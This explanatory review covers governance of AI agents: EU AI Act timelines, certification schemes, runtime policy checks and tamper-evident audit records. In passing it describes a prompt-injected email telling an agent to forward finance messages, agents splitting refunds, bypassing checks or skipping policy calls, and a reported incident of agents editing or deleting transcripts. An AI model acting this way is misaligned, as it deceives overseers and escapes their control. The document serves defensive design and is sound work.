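The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026, the date many papers on agents still give. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August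 2030. An agent that only orders laptops is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants normally would.

The regulation's explanation for the delay supports the case for detailed lists. Its preamble cites the late preparation of the technical standards that were supposed to give providers a way to comply, and late arrangements for assessing conformity. Legislators set the duties in 2024, and two years later companies still lacked an agreed way to meet them. Private lists such as AIUC-1 are meant to fill the gap left by the slow arrival of official standards.

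Under the Act, providers assess their own conformity for most Annex III uses other than biometrics. When an outside body must do the assessment, the amendments include a category of expertise for emerging technologies that explicitly covers agentic AI.

Training is also still partly a legal requirement. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and the amended version requires them to take measures to support it. A gateway could not enforce either version, but an auditor could ask for the training records.

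### Matching a platform to a list

A company that has built technical controls still has to show an assessor which requirements they meet. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches the features of a system to the entries in a list. Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, organize a whole control platform for agents around the NIST framework in this way:

- **Map:** MAESTRO, a method for working out how someone might attack a system of agents.
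- **Measure:** a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the security organization OWASP, combined with SSVC, a method for deciding which faults to fix first.
- **Manage:** the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to red teaming, in which testers attack an agent to find its weaknesses.

The platform includes a service mesh that authenticates traffic between components, a policy engine and software that monitors the agents' behaviour. The crosswalk shows engineers why each component is there and assessors where to look, but it cannot show that a component works. For example, a scoring system listed under Measure shows that the company has a way to rate vulnerabilities, but the assessor still needs the ratings and a record of how the company responded to each vulnerability.

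Crosswalks can also make coverage look firmer than it is. AIUC mapped its standard, AIUC-1, to practices the Financial Stability Board proposed for banks and other financial firms. Under human oversight, it listed review of high-risk output, ways to intervene, human approval for sensitive tools, and detailed records of agent actions, all of which are optional in AIUC-1. AIUC calls the mapping illustrative and labels most of these items as optional, but a bank that saw only "human oversight: covered by AIUC-1" could easily assume that a certified agent needs human approval to use sensitive tools.

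### Certified without an effective check

The main objection to control lists, raised by Koch, is that a company can comply and still have no useful runtime checks. This is easy to imagine with ISO/IEC 42001, because the auditor examines the management system. It is harder with AIUC-1 but still possible. Suppose the procurement agent may use only approved tools, the software checks every argument, and the company has set a transaction cap of EUR 100,000. That could satisfy the text of D003. The agent could still place a EUR 50,000 order that nobody approved, because human approval is optional. Hooks that compare each call with a policy before it runs and logs that reveal tampering are also optional.

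An auditor might well object to a cap that high, but the standard does not set a limit. This is partly deliberate, since the same limit would not suit both a hospital and a travel agency. The company has to set its own through the kind of translation Koch describes, and its choice determines how demanding the audit is.

A second problem is that the audit evidence may be unreliable. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of producing false evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The audit reports concerned SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which companies widely use to demonstrate their information security. According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors. All 259 reports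 that covered a period of operation recorded no security incidents.

Infinity Compliance reported that Delve's chief executive denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated". Shared wording alone would prove little, because auditors often work from templates. The claim that conclusions existed before clients had described their companies is more serious, but it comes from an anonymous source. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications, which would include Delve's clients if the claim is true.

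Certifiers of agents reply that their process is harder to fake because it includes attacks on the agent. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional AIUC-1 accreditation, says that an auditor must review production code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman add that an agent either passes these tests or doesn't, and that insurance gives the tester a financial stake in the result.

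Testing an agent directly is a good remedy for audits that never look at the system, but a clean result still leaves room for failure. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand, or five failures a day for an agent that handles 5,000 such requests a day. This limit also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the agent will meet in use, and attackers look for prompts that the testers missed.

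AIUC also has conflicting financial incentives because it both insures agents and issues the certificates. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to test strictly, but a company that sells certification has a reason to let its customers pass. AIUC also writes the standard and runs the technical tests. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a certification process in which AIUC's team first helps a company fix its gaps and then tests the result. The separate auditor provides some protection against AIUC approving its own advice, but AIUC accredits the auditors.

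AIUC claims less for certificates than its partners do. It discloses its commercial interest and told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not be treated as a synonym for assurance. A certificate ordinarily shows that a system met specified criteria, while assurance, as AIUC uses the term, requires someone to examine the controls on a particular use of the agent, with the tools, permissions and limits it has there. AIUC also warned that heavy reliance on a few assessors or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence", in which many companies share a blind spot.

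The difference matters most when a company buys a certified agent and connects it to its systems. The vendor's certificate cannot cover a mail password that the buyer left within the agent's reach, and a new model or tool may invalidate last quarter's tests. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest.

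## The case for checking every action before it runs

A certificate reflects how an agent behaved in past tests, but the agent may later encounter a new trick or an unusual request. A runtime check evaluates each action before it runs. The case for this check is strongest when nobody can undo the action, such as sending a payment or an email.

The check also has to sit outside the model. Many companies instruct an agent never to send customer data without approval. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an instruction makes a violation less likely but doesn't block one if the agent proposes it anyway. Developers can build checks into the agent's own program, but an agent that writes code may be able to get around them.

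Tallam gives the example of an agent that sorts an employee's morning email. One message contains an instruction to forward the finance team's messages to an outside address. A content filter would have to recognize the instruction as an attack, however it is worded. A check on the action only has to establish that the agent may not forward finance messages outside the company, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the instruction was.

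*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) compares checking every action before it runs to an operating system, which can't stop someone from tricking a user into running a malicious program but limits what the program can do. The paper also cites a joint advisory in which the US agencies CISA and NSA and their allies recommend evaluating policy at every call, not only when the agent starts.

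This argument shows that irreversible actions need an outside check, but not that the check is enough. If the policy lets an agent email any supplier, an attacker can still get the agent to send a supplier false information. Tallam accepts that runtime checks keep an agent within its authority without improving its judgement. How much harm the checks prevent therefore depends on how well the company has defined that authority and how much information the checking software has when it decides.

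### One decision, carried out in four places

Most companies already run several systems that could stop an agent's action, such as firewalls, identity providers, device checks and data-loss filters. Each usually decides separately, using partial information. A data-loss filter, for example, can inspect an email but not the plan that led to it. An action can pass all these systems and still exceed the authority of the person who started the task.

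Tallam's Five-Plane architecture, published in June 2026, moves the decision to one component, the reasoning plane. This is policy software, not the language model's own reasoning. It evaluates the delegation chain, the agent's plan, the events of the session and earlier decisions, then sends instructions to four enforcement planes, which are largely systems the company already has.

In one example, an agent summarizes a quarterly report for an employee. The network plane lets the call reach the document store over a secure connection. The identity plane issues a short-lived credential with reduced permissions, and the endpoint plane confirms that the environment running the agent meets the company's security requirements. The data plane limits the search to finance documents that the employee may read.

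The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points while the agent works:

| Point | Decision in the quarterly report example |
|---|---|
| The agent forms a plan | Allow, because the summary will go only to the employee's private folder |
| It retrieves information | Limit the search to authorized finance documents |
| It selects a tool | Remove permission to write outside the company for the rest of the session |
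| It generates the tool's arguments | Request personal details as coded substitutes |
| It commits the action | Save a checkpoint, then let the call run |
| The tool returns its output | Check the report before the agent uses it |
| The system writes the audit record | Seal the record |

Checking the plan is the most valuable of these checks, because the policy software can reject a harmful sequence of actions before any of them runs. It is also the hardest to implement. Tallam reports that every agent platform lets companies intercept tool calls, but few expose the plan as a separate step. A company that starts with today's platforms may be able to check actions only at the commit point, much as an ordinary gateway does.

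At each point the policy software can simply let the agent continue, or choose one of six responses:

| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pause | Suspend the agent until a condition is resolved |
| Escalate | Send the decision to a person or another authority |
| Narrow | Let the agent continue with fewer permissions |
| Modify | Rewrite the plan, arguments or output |
| Defer | Hold the action until a condition is met, and decide again if a deadline passes |
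| Rollback | Return to a checkpoint and run actions that compensate for completed steps |

Tallam treats an ordinary refusal as a pause that never ends. Under Tallam's definitions, a pause with a time limit differs from defer because the agent resumes when the time runs out, even if nothing has resolved the condition. A company should therefore use defer, or a pause without a time limit, for an irreversible action.

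Escalation rules apply to permissions instead of tool names. Suppose a rule requires approval before the agent emails someone outside the company. The agent could still send that person information by adding them to a meeting, because the invitation includes the meeting details. A rule covering the permission to send information outside the company would require approval for both actions.

Tallam extends this to refunds, arguing that an agent could not avoid approval by splitting a large refund into small credits, because every credit uses the permission to pay out money. That is true only if every payment needs approval, however small. A company that keeps a threshold, like the EUR 5,000 limit on purchases, still needs a running total of payments.

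Rollback can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. Tallam asks companies to classify actions by whether they can be reversed and to require explicit authorization for those that can't. In the architecture's banking example, a person must approve every transfer because the agent could not silently reverse it.

The architecture fails closed. An action waits for each of the four planes that the company has set as synchronous, and does not go ahead if one of them cannot carry out its instruction. The company may instead let a slower plane report afterwards, and roll the action back if that plane fails. That would be too late for an email or a payment, so every relevant plane has to be synchronous for such actions, even if this slows the agent down.

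Each decision leaves an evidence record with six parts:

- the full delegation chain
- the decision, with the instructions to each plane
- the policy clauses that led to it
- a report from each plane on whether it carried out its instruction
- identifiers that link the record to others from the same task
- a cryptographic seal

This is much more than most logs contain. An auditor can tell who started the task, which rule applied and whether the identity system issued the reduced credential. Tallam also says that rerunning the recorded inputs reproduces the decision, but the decision also depends on the state of the session, which is not among the six parts. If the software blocked an email because the agent had read a confidential file earlier, the auditor would have to rebuild that history from linked records, and could fail if one were missing.

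Tallam has built and tested the decision software, but with simulated planes and no live agent.

### Whose authority an agent is using

The delegation chain in the record is also what the policy software uses to work out what the agent may do. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the permissions that every member of the chain holds and that have not expired:

K* = K′₀ ∩ K′₁ ∩ … ∩ K′ₙ

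K′₀ is the set of unexpired permissions held by the person who started the task, and K′ₙ is the set held by the agent about to act. The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in both sets remain.

Suppose an employee asks a planning agent to arrange a purchase, and the planning agent passes the work to an ordering agent. Permissions last until the end of the day unless a time is shown.

| Member of the chain | Permissions |
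|---|---|
| Employee | Read vendor list, read budget, draft order, email vendors (until 17:00) |
| Planning agent | Read vendor list, draft order, email vendors (until 12:00) |
| Ordering agent | Read vendor list, draft order, issue order, email vendors (until 17:00) |

At 11:00 the effective authority is limited to reading the vendor list, drafting orders and emailing vendors. The ordering agent's account can issue orders, perhaps because another department uses it for that, but the employee's cannot. Software that checked only the latest caller would let the order through, and the employee would have used the agent to issue an order the company never allowed them to issue. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

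At 13:00 the effective authority has shrunk to reading the vendor list and drafting an order. The employee and the ordering agent are both still allowed to email vendors, but the planning agent's permission to do so expired at noon, so the chain no longer allows it.

Tallam adds a stricter rule, called attenuation, under which each member can pass on only permissions it holds, and for no longer than it holds them. The system would reject the chain in the table as malformed, because the planning agent could not have given the ordering agent permission to issue orders. If every delegation follows this rule, each member's permissions are a subset of the previous member's, and the intersection is the last member's set. Taking the intersection is still a useful safeguard where agents have standing permissions of their own, as accounts shared between departments often do.

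The chain records the permissions each member held when it delegated the task. If the company then dismisses the employee, the agents keep the delegated authority until it expires, unless the company can cancel it. Tallam requires every permission to expire and recommends short lifetimes, with frequent renewal for long tasks. Each delegator signs its step so that an agent cannot forge a chain with broader permissions, but someone who steals a signing key still can.

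### When two permitted steps add up to a leak

The check on each action must also take the agent's history into account, because narrowing authority along the chain does not stop an agent from reading customer records and then emailing an outsider. The person it works for may have permission to do both.

In *Policies on Paths*, their paper from March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues write each policy as a function with four inputs:

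πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The check for policy j takes four inputs: the agent's identity and registered details (A), the list of steps it has taken (Pᵢ), the step it proposes (s*), and information shared across the organization (Σ), such as which agents have read which kinds of data. It returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1.

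One of the paper's example policies covers data leaks. It gives a score of 0 to any step that sends nothing outside. For a step that does, it divides the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has read during the task by the top of the scale. Suppose a company rates data from 0 (public) to 4 (secret) and gives customer records a 3:

| Steps so far | Proposed step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read customer records | 0 |
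| None | Email an outsider | 0/4 = 0 |
| Read customer records | Email an outsider | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Only the email after the read gets a high score. The system then combines the scores from all its policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₘ)

If a second policy, which discourages very long tasks, scores the email at 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. The company sets the thresholds at which the system lets a step pass, holds it (for example, for a person to approve), or blocks it and ends the task.

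For high-risk agents, another of the paper's policies gives any outside action a score of 1 until the list of steps includes a human approval, so the email has to wait. Once a person approves it, this policy's score falls to 0, but the leak score remains 0.75 because the agent has read the records. The combined score returns to 0.8. If the company blocks everything above 0.7, it will block the approved email, so the leak policy must include an exception for approved messages.

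The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent, but policies often react to the same facts. It also lets small concerns accumulate. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which might block a step that none of them would have blocked alone. Kaptein and colleagues call this an open problem and say that companies don't yet have tools to manage it.

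The paper describes an implementation by Kyvvu, a company with which all three authors are affiliated. It treats the scores as severity ratings rather than probabilities, because nobody yet has enough data to compare them with actual violations. This hardly matters for the leak example, where a yes-or-no rule that blocks outside email after the agent has read confidential data would be enough. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be simple rules of this kind.

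Tallam handles the same case by narrowing the agent's permissions. Once the agent reads a confidential document, the system stops it from sending anything outside for the rest of the session. This needs no scores and is easy to audit, but it blocks even a harmless email to another customer an hour later. A score or an approval step can distinguish that email from a harmful one, but requires more judgement or more work from reviewers.

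Both designs can miss a leak if they can't detect the individual steps. An agent could write a script that reads the database and sends the email in one run, which the checking software would receive as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in an isolated environment that reports each operation separately. An agent could also save confidential text to a file during one task and email the file during the next. Unless the file carries a sensitivity label, the second task's history would have no record that the text is confidential.

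The check must also be impossible to skip. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the policy engine, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine itself and could skip the call. They say agents in Kyvvu's system call the engine before each step, so a buyer would want to know what happens if an agent doesn't.

A related framework, *SARC* (2026), adds a queue for escalated decisions that accounts for how long an action remains reversible. It could use path policies to evaluate its rules.

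### Duties, waivers and conflicting rules

A company that takes history into account still has to decide how to write its rules. Many companies use Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, or Cedar, which Amazon developed. Both are mature languages for deciding whether to permit a request. Joshi and colleagues argue that a company's rules often also cover what must happen after it permits a request. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses deontic logic, which deals with permissions, prohibitions and duties.

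In one example from the AgenticRei paper, an agent is allowed to install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. Rego and Cedar have no built-in way to express that duty, so someone has to write a separate rule that checks for the notification and connect it by hand to the rule that permits the installation. AgenticRei attaches the duty to the permission. When it permits the installation, it registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

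AgenticRei adds a description of the duty to the tool's result and leaves the agent to send the notification. The duty is always recorded, but the model may not fulfil it, and runtime checks are meant to avoid relying on the model. A notification is simple enough that a company would do better to have the gateway send it.

A waiver cancels a duty without changing what the agent is permitted to do. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a bank's payments agent must report some transactions to the US financial crime authority, but the rules exempt certain customers. For an exempt customer, the agent can make the payment without filing a report. Adding another rule that permits the payment would not remove the duty to report, because the payment was already permitted.

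Rules can also conflict. Suppose a company forbids agents to export regulated data but allows exports that the compliance office has approved. Both rules apply to an approved export. According to Joshi and colleagues, the prohibition always overrides the permission in Cedar, while the result in Open Policy Agent depends on the order in which it loads the rules. AgenticRei has a separate rule that gives the permission for approved exports priority over the ban, and the policy names the authority whose approval counts. An auditor can then see which rule prevailed and why.

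Writing limits and priorities into the policy also helps with a slower failure that the paper calls authority creep. A company may deploy an agent as a cautious pilot and then relax its confirmation steps one at a time, until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. If the limit is part of a versioned policy, raising it leaves a record and can require someone's approval.

The paper somewhat overstates what existing languages can't do. Microsoft uses Rego in its Agent Control Specification, where a policy can return allow, warn, deny or escalate. The policy can also take earlier tool calls into account if the surrounding program supplies them. Rego can't collect that history, record a duty or follow up on it by itself, but a company can build those functions around the language, which is the practical route Tallam recommends.

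More expressive rules are also harder to write correctly. The paper's payments policy is supposed to restrict high-value payments, but it permits only payments with treasury approval and refuses everything else by default, so a $20 payment without approval would fail unless another policy allowed it. It also requires a report for every payment with treasury approval, although the text says this requirement should depend on a reporting threshold.

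The policy is only an illustration, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that companies will need better tools for writing and checking such rules. Their prototype only simulates verifying credentials, so it has not been shown to reject forged approvals.

### What Microsoft's toolkit does

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open-source software in April 2026, is the most widely packaged of the systems discussed here, with versions for five programming languages. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists seven packages. The main one is a policy engine that intercepts an agent's actions before they run and accepts rules written in Rego, Cedar or a simpler format. Others give agents cryptographic identities, limit their resource use, shut them down in an emergency, and produce compliance reports.

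The toolkit's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a Microsoft draft of version 1.0, defines four decisions, which are allow, deny, escalate and warn. A warning lets the action run but marks it for review. The specification has no decision for narrowing an agent's permissions or deferring an action, though a separate package can run compensating steps when a long task fails.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit's policy engine does not consider permitted actions in combination. If the rules allow an agent to read a database and to post messages, it can post the customer list in a public channel. *Policies on Paths* and the Five-Plane architecture are meant to prevent this. The toolkit also doesn't track the credentials an agent holds, so an agent given email access for one task may still have it during the next.

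The Agent Control Specification, a newer module, could close part of the first gap. Microsoft defines eight points for checks:

- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when it receives input and when it gives its final output
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call

None of these points is reserved for checking the agent's plan, though a check after a model call could examine a plan in the response. A policy that runs before a tool call can refuse an outside email if the agent has already read confidential data, but the program that runs the agent has to supply that history each time. If a developer leaves it out, the policy receives what looks like an ordinary email.

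Microsoft says the next version of the toolkit will adopt this specification as its policy language. The limitations page still describes version 4.0 as a future release, but *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, already cites the release notes for version 4.0. Some of the listed gaps may therefore have narrowed, and buyers should check them against the version they plan to install.

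Several claims in the announcement go further than the documentation supports:

| Claim in the announcement | Description in the documentation |
|---|---|
| Addresses all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents | Does not detect hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning, or verify where retrieved documents came from |
| Makes security the default | Allows every action if nobody has loaded any policies |
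| Ensures zero policy violations while an agent is in training | Includes a training environment that tracks policy violations |
| Enforces policy in under 0.1 milliseconds | The figure covers the policy engine alone, not identity checks or network delays |

The claim about OWASP's list is true in the sense that Microsoft has matched a feature to each risk. The feature for hijacked goals, for example, is a classifier that evaluates the agent's intent. This shows that Microsoft has considered each risk, but not how often the features work.

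The default setting is the most serious practical problem. The policy engine denies an action if an error occurs while it evaluates the rules, but if a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load the rules, it allows every action. Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed" in that case. A company using the toolkit can avoid this by switching on strict mode, which refuses anything the rules don't explicitly allow.

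The compliance reports need similar caution. Under the draft specification, a control counts as met unless the log contains a violation, so an agent that nobody monitors properly could get a perfect score. The built-in controls for the EU AI Act cover only Article 9 (risk management) and Article 13 (transparency). They leave out Article 12 (logging) and Article 14 (human oversight), although a company can add its own controls.

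The toolkit records its decisions in a hash chain, but the chain does not protect every field. Microsoft warns that someone could change the approver's identity or the policy version without breaking the chain, and plans to fix this in version 1.1 of the specification. The hash also leaves out the separate fields for the policy decision and the rule that matched. An insider could change "deny" to "allow" in the decision field, and the chain would still verify unless the decision also appeared in a protected field.

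The toolkit sends events to outside storage in the background so that recording doesn't delay decisions. If the queue fills up, it discards the oldest events and counts how many it has lost. Oathpost instead writes each decision to the log before answering, which is slower but leaves fewer gaps. The current version of the toolkit also doesn't store its hashes with anyone outside the company, so an administrator who controls the whole log could rewrite it and compute a new hash chain that looks just as valid.

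## The case for evidence that outsiders can verify

Runtime checks sometimes fail, for example when a rule has a gap, an agent finds a route around the gateway, or a reviewer approves the wrong request. The company then has to establish from its records what happened, but other people may have good reason to doubt those records. If a customer blames the company, the administrator who could rewrite the log and its hash chain may be one of the company's own employees. Advocates of verifiable evidence therefore want records that a customer, auditor or court can check without trusting whoever ran the agent.

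Nian and colleagues argue that companies need such records even where blocking works well. Someone may have to explain why the software refused an action, trace what an allowed action did, or find out who overrode a refusal. Better-behaved models would not remove the need, because many failures come from changes in tools, outside services or human approvals. Agents may also interfere with the records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which investigators documented agents' attempts to edit or delete transcripts.

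A record can't recall a payment, so this is a case for adding evidence to runtime checks, not for replacing them.

### What an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a list with five entries:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding that the agent complied with or violated the policy, r is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each entry depends on a different property of the agent system, and an audit that lacks any of them is incomplete or untrustworthy. The failures below are adapted from examples in the paper.

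| Property | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What did the agent do? | The log lists a purchase order but not the vendor or the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | The log contains an approved email but not the blocked attempt before it |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Did the agent comply? | A rule forbids outside calls after the agent reads customer data, but the log omits the type of data it read |
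| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that called a service but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can anyone trust the record? | An employee can edit the log's database without leaving a trace |

These failures may not show up in simple percentages. A log might mention every action but omit nearly all the details needed to reconstruct them, so Nian and colleagues measure the share of actions recorded separately from the share of necessary fields recorded. If a log covers nine of a run's ten phases, the missing phase could contain one step or a thousand. They set no passing scores because an acceptable gap depends on the agent and its risks.

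Evidence integrity has four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3: signed | Another party can verify entries without relying on the original system |

The scale grades how well a record is protected but not how independent its author is, so the company under audit may have signed even a level 3 log itself. Signing an old log protects it only from later changes, and someone may have altered it before it was signed.

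Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any form of tamper-evident record, although the team's own runtime firewall, Aegis, signs and hash-chains its entries.

### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Some gaps affect every rule that depends on the same information. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to decide it, and L the audit record. Nian and colleagues prove that if some field in F is missing from every recorded step that could help decide the rule, then

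π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means that the auditor cannot decide whether the agent complied. The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in F, the relevant steps together don't supply one of them, and so the rule is undecidable.

The laptop record without the approver's identity was one such case. If the log's format has no field for the approver, every order has the same gap, and more entries would not fix it. Adding the field today would make future orders checkable, but not past ones.

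The result is most useful for claims of compliance. An auditor can sometimes find a violation with less information, for example when a complete approval log contains no approval for an order. Before a company chooses the fields in its log, it should therefore list the rules it may have to prove it followed. This works only for rules precise enough for software to check.

### The company signs its own decisions

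The software that authorizes an action is well placed to record which rule it applied. CATP, which Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, built for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, turns that record into a signed receipt. If an agent asks to edit a file in the company's code, the process is as follows:

1. Before the edit runs, the agent's program sends the request to CATP. An adapter converts it into a standard description of the program, the phase, the tool and the tool's input.
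2. CATP loads the policy and applies the first rule that matches. It computes one hash of the policy and another of the full description.
3. It saves the description to disk and adds an entry to a hash-chained log. The entry includes the decision, time, matching rule, reason and both hashes.
4. CATP allows the edit only after both writes succeed. If either fails, it blocks the edit.
5. Later, an auditor asks about the edit. CATP copies the details from the log entry into a receipt, adds a hash of the supporting file, and signs the receipt. The supporting file contains that day's log up to the entry, along with the full description of the edit.
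6. The auditor checks the signature, using a public key obtained separately. The auditor's software then checks the supporting file's hash, the chain, the entry and the description, and confirms that the details in the receipt match the entry.

The hashes in the receipt date from the moment of the decision, so the company can't swap in a stricter policy afterwards. If the company gives the auditor a copy of the policy, the auditor can check it against the recorded hash.

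Zhou's tests showed that the comparison at the end of step 6 is necessary. Zhou ran the verifier on 13 cases, all with valid signatures and most with a deliberate contradiction or omission. The original verifier handled eight correctly, but it accepted receipts in which the decision, tool, time, reason or matching rule disagreed with the log entry. After Zhou added the five missing comparisons, it handled all 13 correctly. Only someone with the signing key could create a validly signed receipt that contradicts the log, but the company under audit may well have that key.

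On Zhou's test computer, CATP added a median of about 85 milliseconds to each action, and checking a receipt took about 174 milliseconds. The receipt was 977 bytes.

A correct receipt can still describe the action too loosely. The Codex adapter joined the parts of a command with spaces, so two commands that printed different text had the same description and the same hash. Similarly, a command to delete one file called "old report" could look identical to one that deletes two files called "old" and "report", and no later check could recover the distinction. Zhou did not show that the current version of Codex would send such commands in this form.

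The auditor also has to trust the computer running CATP, the holder of the signing key, and the agent's program, which must report each action and obey a refusal. The receipt proves that the key's holder vouched for a decision about the edit, not that the edit took place.

### Validating a whole run

A receipt for one edit reveals little about the agent's other actions. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes checking an entire run. The validator needs a contract that sets out what the agent may do, a trace of events, and a replay context with the software versions, settings and inputs required to reproduce the run.

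Each event in the trace has a signature covering its place in the sequence, the contract, the permission used, the gateway's decision, and hashes of the input and the resulting change. The validator confirms that the trace is well formed and then tests five conditions:

- A valid contract authorized the run before the agent changed anything.
- The gateway allowed each change, and its permission covered that change.
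- Nothing changed on any branch of the run that the gateway had refused.
- The hashes and signatures link the events in order.
- The recorded settings and inputs match the replay context.

If the run passes, the system issues a certificate. Its signature covers the contract's identifier, hashes of the trace and the replay context, the key's identifier, the result and the time.

In the paper's example, an agent may look up a share price but not trade. If the gateway refuses an order and the trace nevertheless contains a trade that follows from it, the run fails the third condition. If the trade never reached the trace, the validator has nothing to find. Rhodes and Kang include this risk in their limit on the chance that an attacker can get an improper run accepted:

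chance of acceptance ≤ negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The term negl(λ) is the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography. The other three terms are the chances that a change goes unrecorded, that the run depends on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs out of order. Stronger signatures can't reduce them. The limit assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

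A company can reduce the risk of unrecorded changes by giving only one component the credentials to make them. That component must record each change and receive a signed acknowledgement before carrying it out. The protection fails if someone leaves a working password elsewhere.

In tests on one machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, which increased the time for a single short action by 66% and for a batch of 50 running in parallel by 4.4%. A typical trace of eight events compressed to 1.1 kilobytes, though the inputs needed for replay could make the total ten to a hundred times larger. In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, the validator rejected every trace with an injected bypass or alteration. The bypasses left events in the trace without a valid gateway decision, so the trials did not measure how often changes would go unrecorded.

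The gateway signs the certificate with its own key, so an outsider who doubts the company should ask for the trace and run the validator independently.

### Outside authorities sign the facts

A gateway can read a prescription that an agent tries to issue, but it can't verify from the text that the doctor's licence is valid. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the licensing authority sign a statement confirming this. The proposal follows institutions' existing controls on doctors and financial officers, which require evidence from others before an important act.

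The agent first declares its intended action. A central hub replies with a random identifier for the request and a list of the facts required. The agent then collects a signed statement from each authority. Each signature covers the source, the request's identifier, an expiry time and the facts. The agent carries the statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the authorities' keys.

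The hub verifies each statement's signature against a key registered in advance. It also confirms that each statement belongs to this request and has not expired, and that no required statement is missing. Then it combines the verified facts and applies the policy, refusing the action unless a rule permits it. For a software release, the example policy requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, no unresolved comments, and no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. The hub logs the signed statements with its decision, so a third party can check them and reapply the policy.

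The independence this adds depends on who the authorities are. Many companies run their own testing and code-review systems, whose statements would be independent of the agent but not of the company. A licensing body provides stronger evidence because the company doesn't control it.

A signature proves that an authority made a statement, but the statement can still be false, even if the authority is independent. The authority can also lose control of its key. A licence could be revoked after the authority signs, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends short expiry times or a final check just before the action. The hub is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measurements of it. Collecting several statements takes time, which is easier to justify for a prescription than for a routine email.

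### The receiving service signs what it received

An authority's statement supports the decision to act, but the service that receives the agent's request can better record what the agent did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, in which this service writes the receipt, much as a notary records an agreement between other people. For the laptop order described earlier, the supplier's ordering system would sign the receipt, and neither the agent nor the company running it could forge that signature.

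The receipt contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service encrypts these details so that only the agent's owner can read them. It takes the owner's public key from the signed authorization token that the agent presents, so the agent can't substitute another key. The service then signs the encrypted details along with a readable header that identifies the service's key, the token and the transparency log that will hold the receipt. A transparency log is a public, append-only record. In Sello, independent witnesses sign the log's state so that its operator can't secretly rewrite it.

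To check the agent's activity, the owner:

1. computes the hash of the token and searches the log for receipts that contain it
2. confirms that each receipt names the log it came from, and checks the proof that the log includes it
3. looks up the service's public key and verifies the signature
4. decrypts the receipt and reads it

Someone who steals a service's key could put a false date on a receipt but could not change the time the log accepted it. Sello therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt came before or after the service cancelled the key.

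Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt was 467 bytes. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so the times don't include sending anything over a network.

The owner has to trust that the service's key is safe and that the service isn't helping the agent's operator invent receipts. If several independent services took part in a transaction, comparing their receipts makes a false one more likely to stand out. If there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have used services that don't issue them. The log could also return some genuine receipts and withhold others, a problem that Figuera leaves to future versions.

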